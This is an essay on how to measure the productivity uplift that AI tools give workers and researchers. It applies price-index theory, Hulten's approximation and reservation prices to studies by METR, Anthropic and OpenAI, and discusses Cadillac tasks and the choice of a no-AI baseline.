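Diewert (2021) gives the proof for prices in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*. The old basket provides the old standard of living, so at new prices, the cheapest way to reach that standard can't cost more than the old basket. The Laspeyres index is therefore at least as high as the true index for the old standard of living. The same reasoning applied to the new basket shows that the Paasche index is at most as high as the true index for the new standard. If multiplying every quantity by the same factor multiplies value by that factor, the true index is the same for every standard of living and lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres indexes.

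Diewert also describes how to estimate the true index from its two bounds, the Laspeyres and Paasche indices. Their geometric mean, called the Fisher index, is a good approximation if the bounds are not too far apart, and it is exact for a family of value functions that includes METR's square root. The Fisher index is √(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41 in the first engineer example and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24 in the second.

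For the example researcher, the three measures and this estimate depend on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work:

| Elasticity | Old tasks | Value | New tasks | Geometric mean of old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed mix) | 1.6x | 1.6x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.78x | 2.0x | 1.79x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 3.4x | 2.33x |
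| Infinite | 1.6x | 4x | 4x | 2.53x |

Uplift on old tasks is the same in every row because it depends only on how the researcher spent a week before having AI. Uplift on new tasks rises because a researcher who can easily replace other work with code spends more of the week coding. The geometric mean works well up to an elasticity of 1 but is much too low when the two kinds of work are close substitutes.

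Statistical agencies get data on prices much faster than data on what people buy, so they mostly use old baskets. The US price index for October 1999 used purchases from 1993 to 1995. With AI, the new basket of tasks is often easier to observe than the old one, because transcripts record what people ask an AI to do, while few people kept detailed records of their work before they had it. Uplift on new tasks, the upper bound, is therefore often the easiest measure to calculate.

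### When the order reverses

Uplift on old tasks can be higher than uplift on new tasks if any of the three assumptions fails. The National Research Council makes the equivalent point about price indexes, that a Laspeyres index is usually higher than a Paasche index in practice but doesn't have to be.

The assumption about proportions is doubtful for consumers. As Diewert notes, it implies that people who become richer buy more of everything at the same rate, which the evidence contradicts. It may be wrong for researchers too. Suppose the example researcher still needs the same amount of code each week, which used to take 20 hours to write, and the time saved is best spent on other work. With AI, they code for 5 hours and do other work for 35. The old week's work would take them 25 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on old tasks is still 1.6x. Their present week's work would take 20 + 35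 = 55 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is only 1.38x.

The researcher has made no mistake here, but the uplift in value is no longer a single number. If value means the amount of other work done, it has risen from 20 hours to 35, an uplift of 1.75x, which is outside both bounds. Measured in time, the uplift is 1.6x for reaching the old level of value and 1.38x for reaching the new one.

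People may also be wrong about where AI helps. Suppose AI doubles the engineer's speed at writing documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. They therefore move time to pull requests, spending 6 hours a day on them and 2 on documents. They produce 4 documents and 6 pull requests, which would take 10 hours without AI. The uplift is 10/8 = 1.25x on new tasks, 1.33x on old tasks and only 1.22x in value. Such errors are plausible, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

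METR lists further reasons why people's choices may not maximize value today. Someone may spend time on AI tools that don't help yet because they want to learn how to use them or what they can do. It is also hard to give people incentives to maximize their productivity. Finally, there is no standard way to divide work into tasks, and a different division can change the result.

### Hulten's approximation

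The uplifts measured on old and new tasks only put bounds on the uplift in value. To get a single estimate, economists often use Hulten's theorem (1978). Under this theorem, when an activity becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by the activity's share of costs times the percentage gain. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 1% faster, output rises by about 0.5%.

AI can make a task several times as fast, which is not a small change. The usual extension is the weighted geometric mean of the speedups, or in logarithms:

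- ln(uplift in value) ≈ Σ(time share × ln(speedup))

For the engineer whose pull requests take half as long, this gives 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35, or an uplift of e^0.35 = 1.41x. The fivefold speedup gives 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.80, or 2.24x, and the example researcher gets 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69, or 2.0x. These equal the earlier uplifts in value because all three cases have an elasticity of 1.

The logarithm appears because people do more of a task as it gets faster. Cunningham and Whitfill show this with a demand curve, which plots how often someone does a task against the time it takes. In the first engineer example, the time per pull request falls from 60 minutes to 30, and the engineer goes from 4 pull requests a day to 8. Saving 30 minutes on each of 4 pull requests would save 2 hours, and saving it on each of 8 would save 4 hours. The saving is between the two because the number of pull requests rises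 gradually as the time falls. If the engineer always spends 4 hours a day on pull requests, adding up the savings over many small steps gives 4 × ln 2, or 2.77 hours.

At elasticities below 1 the approximation is too high, and above 1 it is too low.

The sum is a logarithm, so it has to be converted to a percentage. The researcher's 0.69 means 100% more output, not 69% more. For small gains the two figures are close.

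### Claude's estimated effect on the US economy

To estimate Claude's effect on the US economy, Tamkin and McCrory applied Hulten's theorem to a sample of 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They had Claude estimate how long the work in each conversation would take a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the work would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and the average time saving was 80% (a 5x speedup).

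Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database and took the median estimate for each task. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time, for example that programmers spend 23% of it writing and maintaining code. The researchers weighted the log of each task's speedup by its share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages. They treated tasks that didn't appear in the sample as having no speedup.

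They found that if the whole economy adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain. METR's summary of the calculation gives a total gain of about 17%, but that figure is a logarithm (0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177). Converted to a percentage increase, the total gain is 19%, about what 1.8% a year compounds to over a decade.

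With the same share and speedup, uplift on old tasks would be 1.10x. If people still spent 11% of their time on these tasks, as Hulten's approximation assumes, uplift on new tasks would be 1.44x. The 19% estimate therefore depends heavily on assuming an elasticity of 1.

It also relies on Claude's judgment of how long tasks take. Tamkin and McCrory tested this on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. The estimates of time saved have no such check, and they leave out work users do after the conversation, such as correcting the result.

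The time shares are even less certain. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that Tamkin and McCrory tested only whether Claude gave consistent answers to differently worded prompts, not whether the shares were right. Weighting tasks by time can change the results a great deal. By a common method of counting tasks, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's job, including treatment plans and records, but the paper estimates that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time.

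### METR's objection

METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is probably too high, although its time shares describe work before AI, which might suggest that it is a lower bound on the uplift in value. Each O\*NET task is a group of many different tasks. For example, one O\*NET task covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". The 5x speedup comes from specific requests to Claude, such as turning source material into a memo, but the calculation applies it to everything in the group.

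Suppose an office worker spends 11% of their time on memos. Before AI, a fifth of that time went to memos that summarize a document, which Claude makes 5 times as fast. The rest went to memos based on talking to colleagues, where Claude doesn't help. AI then speeds up only 2.2% of the old work, and Hulten's approximation gives a gain of 3.6%. But a sample of the worker's conversations with Claude would contain only the summaries, so it would look as if all memos had become 5 times as fast, which would give a gain of 19%.

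People may also write more summaries and fewer of the other memos once summaries are quick to write. The total time spent on memos could then stay the same, and the O\*NET data would not show the change. METR concludes that if people substitute enough within these groups, even a huge speedup on the observed tasks is compatible with almost no uplift in value.

Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge part of this problem. They write that people probably use Claude for the tasks where they expect it to help most, and that their method assumes the time estimates are reliable averages for all instances of a task.

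Anthropic revisited the estimate in its fourth Economic Index report, in January 2026, using a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from its API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. It reduced each task's speedup according to how often Claude succeeded at the task, which lowered the extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. It also varied the elasticity between the tasks in an occupation. At an elasticity of 0.5, the extra growth is 0.7 to 0.9 points without the adjustment for success and 0.6 to 0.8 with it. At 1.5, it is 2.2 to 2.6 points without the adjustment.

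Neither adjustment resolves METR's objection. The elasticities apply between O\*NET tasks, so everything within one task still gets the same speedup. The success rate, which Anthropic suggests could stand in for the share of a task on which workers use AI, covers only the requests that people brought to Claude. In the memo example, Claude might succeed at every summary and still be no help with four fifths of the old work.

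The report's estimate depends heavily on which tasks count as sped up. Anthropic counted a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, which gave an estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year. With a minimum of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points, because a handful of conversations would be enough to apply a speedup to all the work in a group. Anthropic chose the cutoff of 200 because it reproduced the earlier result, so the 1.8 figure doesn't independently confirm that result.

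Answering the objection would require data on how people divided their time within each O\*NET task before AI and how much faster each part has become. Conversations with Claude can't provide this because they don't include the work that people never brought to Claude.

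## Tasks people could not or would not do without AI

Calculating a speedup requires an estimate of how long the task would take without AI. People now use AI for some tasks they could not or would not have done without it. A recruiter who can't program would never finish a piece of software alone, so the time without AI is infinite and the speedup is undefined. A programmer could build the same software alone in three months, but might never have thought it worth the time. The programmer's speedup may be 100x or more, but it is a poor measure of how much more valuable their work has become.

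Uplift on old tasks omits both the tasks people could not do without AI and those they chose not to do, since neither was part of their work before AI. Uplift on new tasks includes both, but it becomes infinite if even one task was impossible without AI. If people could have done a task without AI but didn't, they presumably thought it wasn't worth the time. The same inference can't be made about tasks they were unable to do, because they never had that choice.

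### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that a person does only because AI makes it quick, and for which the time saved greatly overstates the value added. Cunningham compares AI to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. Toyota drivers who switch are better off, but by less than the full difference between the old prices, because they could have paid that difference before and chose not to.

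Cunningham and Whitfill make the argument with the demand curve for a task. Suppose a researcher could use four small software tools a year. The first would be worth 10 hours of their other work, the second 8, the third 6 and the fourth 4. Each tool takes 120 hours to build by hand, so they build none. With AI, each takes 4 hours, so they build all four, though the fourth is only just worth building.

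The four tools are worth 28 hours of other work and take 16 hours to build with AI, a gain of 12 hours. This gain is the area under the demand curve between 4 and 120 hours per tool. All of it lies below 10 hours, because the researcher would build no tools if each took longer than that. Uplift on new tasks is instead a saving of 116 hours on each of the four tools, or 464 hours, almost 39 times the real gain. If each tool took 1,200 hours by hand, the apparent saving would grow to 4,784 hours and the real gain would still be 12 hours.

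One of the two METR researchers started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost no personal software before, which suggests that such software was worth little to him compared with the effort of building it without AI.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial said they had started choosing tasks that suited the strengths of AI agents. However, METR's survey of technical workers found a smaller gap than METR expected between the median answers for speed (3x) and value (1.4x to 2x). Either Cadillac tasks take up less of people's time than METR expected, or respondents partly discounted them when estimating their speed.

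### What people's choices reveal about value

A person's choices put bounds on how much a task is worth to them, even if nobody knows the demand curve. Suppose someone spends 4 hours with AI building a tool that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The tool is worth at least 4 hours of their other work, because they chose to build it with AI, and less than 120, because they hadn't already built it by hand. The net gain is therefore between 0 and 116 hours.

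If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours of their week, the week's output is worth between 40 and 156 hours of ordinary work, so the uplift in value is between 1x and 3.9x. The academic's website in METR's survey is the same case, and the 3.9x calculated for it is the upper limit.

In a more extreme example from Cunningham, someone might spend five minutes a day using ChatGPT to produce literature reviews that would take 8 hours by hand, a speedup of roughly 100x. By the same reasoning, their uplift in value is only between 1x and about 2x, although they would appear to do 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day.

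Knowing what a person chose when a task would have taken an intermediate amount of time narrows the range. If an older AI model would have cut the time to build the tool from 120 hours to 20, and the person still didn't build it, the upper limit on their uplift falls from 3.9x to 1.4x. To collect this kind of evidence, Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay to every task, such as five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles, and seeing which tasks they drop.

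The upper limit holds only if the person could have spent 120 hours on the tool and needed it then as much as they do now. Someone with a deadline in two weeks can't spend three weeks on a tool, however valuable it is. The lower limit can also fail, because people may build things for fun or to find out what AI can do.

### Four years of bug fixes at Anthropic

In a 2025 survey of Anthropic staff, 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Anthropic gives a later example from April 2026, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a human would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and requires keeping a lot of unfamiliar context in mind.

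Four years is about 1,000 working days, or 1.25 days per fix. Anthropic doesn't report how long the engineer spent on the project. The speedup would be about 200x if they spent one week and 50x if they spent four, but neither figure would measure the uplift in value.

If Anthropic could have assigned someone to this work and chose not to, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's other work. If the project was a sensible use of resources, the fixes were worth at least the engineer's time on it plus the cost of running Claude. These limits are very far apart, so the fixes could have been worth, say, three years of engineering even if Anthropic was right not to do them by hand.

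The true upper limit may be lower, because an engineer working by hand wouldn't have had to fix every bug. They could have started with the bugs that caused the most errors and stopped when the next fix was no longer worth 1.25 days of work. If nobody did that, the individual fixes were probably worth little, unless it was hard to tell which bugs mattered most. The thousandfold reduction in errors doesn't show how much the fixes were worth either, because that depends on the starting error rate. Users would notice the improvement if one request in a hundred had been failing, but few would if it had been one in ten million.

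The project was also partly beyond what one person could do. An engineer who started in April 2026 would have finished in 2030, and much of the code would probably have changed by then. A large team could have finished sooner, but each member would have had to learn the unfamiliar code.

### Reservation prices for new goods

Economists face the same problem when a new product goes on sale, because it has no earlier price to put into a price index. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applies a solution John Hicks proposed in 1940. The index uses a reservation price, the price that would have reduced demand to zero, for the period before the product existed. The product's arrival then counts as a fall from the reservation price to the actual price.

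Hausman used data on how demand for cereals responded to prices to estimate the reservation price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal introduced in 1989, at about twice its actual price. By his rough calculation, ignoring new brands could make a price index for cereal about 25% too high, or about 20% if a new brand lets its maker charge more for its existing ones.

The equivalent of a reservation price for a task is the longest time someone would be willing to spend on it. For the researcher who builds four tools, this is 10 hours per tool, so AI has in effect cut the time for a tool from 10 hours to 4. The 120 hours a tool would take without AI are irrelevant because the researcher would not have spent them, just as the cost of having a single box of cereal made to order before 1989 is irrelevant.

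Diewert, Fox and Schreyer (2019), in *Experimental Economics and the New Commodities Problem*, propose estimating reservation prices by asking people how much compensation they would need to give up a product:

- reservation price ≈ 2 × compensation per unit − current price

The researcher's four tools are worth 28 hours of other work, or 7 hours each, and each takes 4 hours to build. The formula gives 2 × 7 − 4 = 10 hours, which is correct because the value falls by the same amount from each tool to the next. The method also assumes that people's preferences haven't changed since before the product existed. Diewert and colleagues are unsure how well the formula works for truly novel products.

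A reservation price can be infinite while the gain remains finite. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, show this for demand with a constant elasticity of substitution. For uplift, suppose nobody did an activity before AI, and it now takes up a share s of working time. If AI doesn't speed up any other work and σ is the elasticity between the new activity and the rest, then:

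- uplift in value = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)), for σ above 1

| Elasticity | New activity takes 10% of the week | New activity takes 50% of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.23x | 4x |
| 2 | 1.11x | 2x |
| 3 | 1.05x | 1.41x |
| 5 | 1.03x | 1.19x |

Someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on work that was impossible before AI gains 11% overall at an elasticity of substitution of 2, even though their uplift on the new tasks is infinite. The gain is limited because other work can partly replace the new activity. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the formula would imply that the person produced nothing of value before AI. That rules out such low elasticities for entirely new activities, although they may be realistic between coding and other research work.

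The results also depend on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Hausman's more cautious method replaces the curve with a straight line, which cuts the 11% gain to 2.8%. Diewert and Feenstra, using sales data for frozen juice, estimated gains from new products that were about five times as large with a constant elasticity as with a more flexible formula.

### Remedies for an infinite time without AI

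Suppose someone's 40-hour week includes 36 hours of work that AI doesn't affect and 4 hours on a data analysis that they could never have done without it. Their uplift for the week depends on how a study handles the missing time:

| Remedy | Uplift for the week | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the analysis out | 1x | Newly possible work adds little value |
| Cap the time without AI at 40 hours | 1.9x | The cap reflects what the analysis is worth |
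| Report completion rates separately | 1x, plus one more finished task | The finished tasks are comparable with and without AI |
| Use a specialist's time of 20 hours | 1.4x | A specialist would otherwise have done the work |
| Value the result at 8 hours of other work | 1.1x | Someone can judge what the result is worth |

Anthropic's staff poll used the first remedy by asking only about projects people would have worked on even without AI. This makes the question easier to answer, but the resulting 4x figure excludes projects like the 800 fixes.

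A cap is simple to apply, but the result depends mostly on where the study sets it. A cap of 120 hours would give 3.9x, and one of 400 hours would give 10.9x. The best cap is the longest time the person would have been willing to spend, which is their reservation price in hours.

Completion rates are useful in trials where some people give up. In the 2022 trial of GitHub Copilot, 78% of programmers with the tool finished the exercise, compared with 70% without it. The average times covered only those who finished. If Copilot kept some slower programmers from giving up, their long times would make its speedup look smaller. A median over all participants avoids this problem if more than half of each group finish, because it can count everyone who gave up as slower than everyone who finished.

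*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the specialist remedy, in which an AI model estimates how long an experienced human would need for requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one request estimated to take more than 8 hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

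The model's estimates for 1,000 problems from a competitive programming website had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This suggests that the model can distinguish easy problems from hard ones, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of its estimates for projects that take days.

If a specialist can do the job, the time they would need is finite, but it measures how much expert labor would produce the same result, not how much more the user achieves with AI. The specialist's price can be more informative. If someone could have hired a programmer for $1,000 and chose not to, the software was probably worth less to them than $1,000 plus the trouble of arranging the work.

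Valuing the results of the work directly gives the closest estimate of uplift in value. In one survey question, METR asks people how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Respondents can answer even if they could not have done some of that work without AI, because they can imagine doing something else of equal value.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month's access. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value. It suggests asking employers instead, and taking away some respondents' access for a month so that the answers have consequences.

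### Staff working outside their specialty

Many tasks that one person can't do are easy for a colleague. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), over a quarter of the output tokens Codex generated for the company's staff in business functions were for engineering or coding. This doesn't measure the share of working hours or value. Coding agents can produce a lot of text in little human time, so the share of these employees' hours may be much smaller.

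Some of these employees presumably could not have written the code themselves, but OpenAI employs many people who could. The company could therefore have done most of this work without AI if its engineers had had time. Suppose a finance analyst spends 4 hours with an agent on a script that an engineer would have written in 2. The specialist remedy gives a speedup of 0.5x, even though the analyst could not have written the script alone. If the engineers were always busy with more important work, the script was probably worth less to the company than the 2 hours an engineer would have spent writing it plus the time needed to explain the task.

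It can take an analyst a while to explain a problem to a specialist. Anthropic found that success with Claude Code depends on how well people understand the problem they are trying to solve, not on whether they have coding training. Counting only a specialist's coding time may therefore understate how long the alternative would take, because the specialist would also need time to understand the analyst's problem.

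OpenAI is also an unusually favorable place for this kind of work. Johnston and colleagues don't consider its usage representative of a typical organization. They point out that its staff know the models well, have no usage limits and share a lot of advice.

### When leaving new tasks out hides real gains

Being too wary of Cadillac tasks leads to the opposite error, understating uplift. Diewert and colleagues show that an index covering only products available at both dates usually understates growth in real consumption. Measuring uplift only on old tasks similarly misses the entire gain from new ones. This gain is only 12 hours a year for the researcher with four tools, but it could be much larger if AI makes valuable research possible. If half of someone's week goes to such research, the table above gives an uplift of 2x at an elasticity of 2, while a study that omits the new research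 would report 1x.

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why such research is hard to include in a speedup. Agents based on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power.

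Nobody knows whether the two researchers would ever have reached 97%, or how long it would have taken them, so a speedup can't be calculated. The scores show that the agents got further than the researchers, but not how valuable their result was. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and designed the scoring.

Even when people could have done the research without AI, their choice of whether to do it shows only what it was worth to them. In Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), the Stanford professor Andrew Hall describes asking Claude Code to update a five-year-old paper on universal voting by mail. Hall thinks researchers should update papers like this over time, but says "no one ever does that". One likely reason is that a new paper does more for a researcher's career than an update. The update could therefore be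 worth more to other researchers and election officials than the time Hall would have been willing to spend on it.

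## What "without AI" means: choosing the baseline

An uplift figure compares work with AI to work without it, but "without AI" can mean work done with no AI at all, with only the AI that existed at some past date, with only the previous model, or by the present staff the day after they lose access to AI.

For the example researcher, the coding that took 20 hours a week before AI now takes 5. The table adds made-up times for other baselines. The last column covers all of the old week's work, including the 20 hours that AI doesn't speed up.

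| Baseline | Hours for the same code | Coding speedup | Speedup for the old week's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff who suddenly lose AI | 25 | 5x | 1.8x |
| The researcher's own work before AI | 20 | 4x | 1.6x |
| A world that never had AI and built other tools | 15 | 3x | 1.4x |
| AI from a few years ago | 12.5 | 2.5x | 1.3x |
| The previous model | 7.5 | 1.5x | 1.1x |

### Published wordings

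According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, technical staff estimated their uplift "relative to zero AI assistance". METR's survey of technical workers asks how long people would have needed "if you had not had access to AI". Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate the hours a human professional would need "without AI assistance", so their baseline is an imagined professional rather than the user. All three baselines exclude old models as well as new ones. But people answering such a question still have to decide whether to imagine having just lost AI or never having had it.

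Other authors allow AI up to a certain date. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ask how many weeks of work "with no post-2024 AIs" would equal one week with newer ones. In late 2024, the AI Futures Project's forecasters asked four frontier AI researchers to compare their progress with what it would have been without any AI released after 2022. The median answer was 1.15x.

A recent cutoff makes the comparison easier, because people remember how they worked a year or two ago better than how they worked before AI. However, it leaves out the uplift AI already provided by that date. If the AI of 2024 gave a team an uplift of 1.3x, a 2x uplift relative to 2024 means 2.6x relative to no AI. Readers can also miss the cutoff date, as did one visitor to the forecasters' website who thought its speedups were relative to no AI, although the baseline included models from 2022 or 2023.

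A company that compares its output with its own past can run into the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by adopting AI. Its developers had been using the AI code editor Cursor since at least February, so the baseline already included some AI use. If nothing else changed, doubling that baseline would mean more than doubling the output per engineer without AI.

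METR's survey shows how much the choice of baseline can matter over a single year. On one question about the value of their work, the median respondent put uplift relative to no AI at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Relative to the AI of a year earlier, uplift in March 2026 was about 1.5x (2/1.3). This is rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of people's own ratios, and because respondents had to recall their 2025 uplift.

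### Losing AI and never having had it

If a company's AI stopped working tomorrow, its staff would probably be slower than they were before AI, because they would be out of practice at writing code by hand and would have to maintain a lot of agent-written code that nobody knows well. The drop in output would therefore overstate what AI had added. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research includes a similar measure, "current work acceleration", which is how much slower the company would have been at last week's work without AI. That measure can also be too high, because last week's work includes Cadillac tasks.

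In a world that never had AI, the company would have hired and trained more people and built better conventional tools, so uplift relative to that world is lower. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for some of this adaptation. Their baseline company has the staff and computing power it would have if past growth had continued, and its new researchers get time to settle in. It can still use AI to generate training data or as the subject of experiments, but not to choose experiments or write the code for them.

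Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this baseline because actual staff numbers can change the multiplier even if the AI stays the same. Suppose 100 researchers with AI produce as much as 400 would without it, an uplift of 4x. The company then lays off 50 people whose work AI has taken over, and output stays the same. Measured against the remaining 50 working without AI, uplift has doubled to 8x. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their approach the "least bad solution" they have found. Nobody can observe the staff a company would have hired, so the figure depends on how one extrapolates the trend.

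Experiments suggest that people can do worse after losing AI than if they had never used it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group had AI for 12 problems and then worked on several more without it. While they had AI, they solved more problems and gave up less often than a control group that never had it. Afterwards, they solved fewer and skipped more than the control group. More people dropped out of the control group, which may have inflated the gap, and the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

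*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier results with AI overstated their ability. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Both experiments used short exercises, so they provide little evidence about how much skill a professional programmer loses over a year.

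Sudden bans provide evidence from real work. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access to ChatGPT allows more precise estimates than gradual adoption, because it affects all users at once rather than only those who chose to adopt the tool. This avoids self-selection, but it still measures the effect of losing access.

The review *AI and jobs* (2025) covers a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. The study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output on GitHub, but less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban. ChatGPT had been public for only about five months, so few developers could have depended on it much. A ban today would probably have a larger effect because AI is far more capable and people have built their work around it.

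### Chaining uplift over several models

If one generation of AI gives an uplift of 1.3x over working without AI, and the next gives 1.5x over the first, the combined uplift is 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95x, provided both figures cover the same tasks. A task that takes 60 minutes without AI would take 46.2 minutes with the first generation and 30.8 with the second, and 60/30.8 is 1.95. Adding the gains in output, 30% and 50%, would give 1.8x, which is too low. Adding the time savings, 23% and 33%, would give a saving of 56%, or 2.3x, which is too high.

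The product can be badly wrong if the tasks change between the two comparisons. Suppose the first generation makes all of a developer's old tasks 1.3 times as fast. The developer then starts spending half of a 40-hour week on dashboards, which they never built before and can build 10 times as fast with AI as by hand. The second generation makes building dashboards another 3 times as fast and leaves the speed of other tasks unchanged. The same week's work now takes 20 + 20/3 = 26.7 hours instead of 40, so a study comparing the two generations would correctly report a 1.5x speedup.

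- **Old tasks:** The second generation doesn't help with these, so the combined uplift is still 1.3x.
- **New tasks:** Without AI, the week's work would take 20 × 1.3 + 20 × 10 = 226 hours. The combined uplift is 226/26.7, or 8.5x.

The product of 1.95x is wrong for both sets of tasks. But uplifts in value can be multiplied even when the tasks change, because the value produced with the first generation cancels out. This requires judging value by the same standard throughout.

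Dividing a newer model's uplift figure by an older model's can give the gain from switching to the newer one. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay divided Anthropic's figure of 4x for Mythos Preview by the earlier 2.52x for Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that Mythos was 59% better for productivity. But the 4x is a geometric mean and the 2.52x is an arithmetic mean, which is never lower than the geometric mean of the same answers. If the commenter had divided by the median answer for Opus 4.6, which was 2x, Mythos would look 100% better. The respondents also differed, since 16 people answered the earlier survey and METR describes the later one as a 130-person Slack poll.

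The AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate how quickly uplift is growing. According to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a factor of 3.2. The forecasters expect that staff overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth is still informative unless this bias has increased a lot.

An error that multiplies every answer by the same factor doesn't affect the 3.2x, because it cancels in the division. But the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, where it doesn't cancel. If staff always overestimated uplift by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's early-2025 trial, the true starting point would be 0.83x. Uplift minus 1 would then start below zero and have no doubling time.

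### METR's experiment of August 2025

METR began its second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the slowdown it had measured in the first. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new participants worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

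The estimated speedup was 1.22x for returning developers (confidence interval 0.92x to 1.61x) and 1.04x for new developers (0.92x to 1.18x). Both intervals include 1x, which would mean no effect.

In February 2026, METR called the experiment's data an unreliable signal, mainly because a growing share of developers refused to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they chose themselves. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction. Based on its interviews and surveys, though, METR thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI.

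Most of the problems METR found probably bias the estimate downward:

- Developers who expected the most from AI stayed away, and others withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, work without AI looks faster than it was.
- Some reported differences in quality, such as in how many tests they wrote. If they did more thorough work with AI, the extra time counted against it.

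METR concludes that its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. But some bias may also push the estimate too high, because many participants were used to AI by then and may have worked more slowly when it was forbidden than if they had never had it.

METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a few tasks with very large speedups can change the result a lot. If the tasks developers withheld would have taken a fifth of their total hours without AI, and AI makes those tasks 10 times as fast, an uplift of 1.04x becomes 1.27x. If those tasks would have taken half of the hours, it becomes 1.88x.

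*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tried to estimate the bias from METR's public data. AI reduced time by 6% in the whole sample, and by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those in the sample that gained most. This raised the estimate to 20% less time, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high speedup, but the method can't account for gains much larger than those in the sample, such as the 10x gain on a task that one developer avoided submitting.

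### Alternatives to a group without AI

The no-AI baseline still has a clear meaning, but researchers can increasingly observe it only for the people and tasks that AI helps least. Measuring it for other work is expensive. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it, paying someone $50 an hour to do it costs $100 with AI and $1,000 without. At the original rate of $150 an hour, the task without AI costs $3,000. For most of a laboratory's work, staff or a model must therefore guess how long it would take without AI.

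METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also choose the tasks itself so that developers can't withhold the ones that suit AI, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Or it could have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, though it expects that more developers would then refuse to take part and the results would be less precise.

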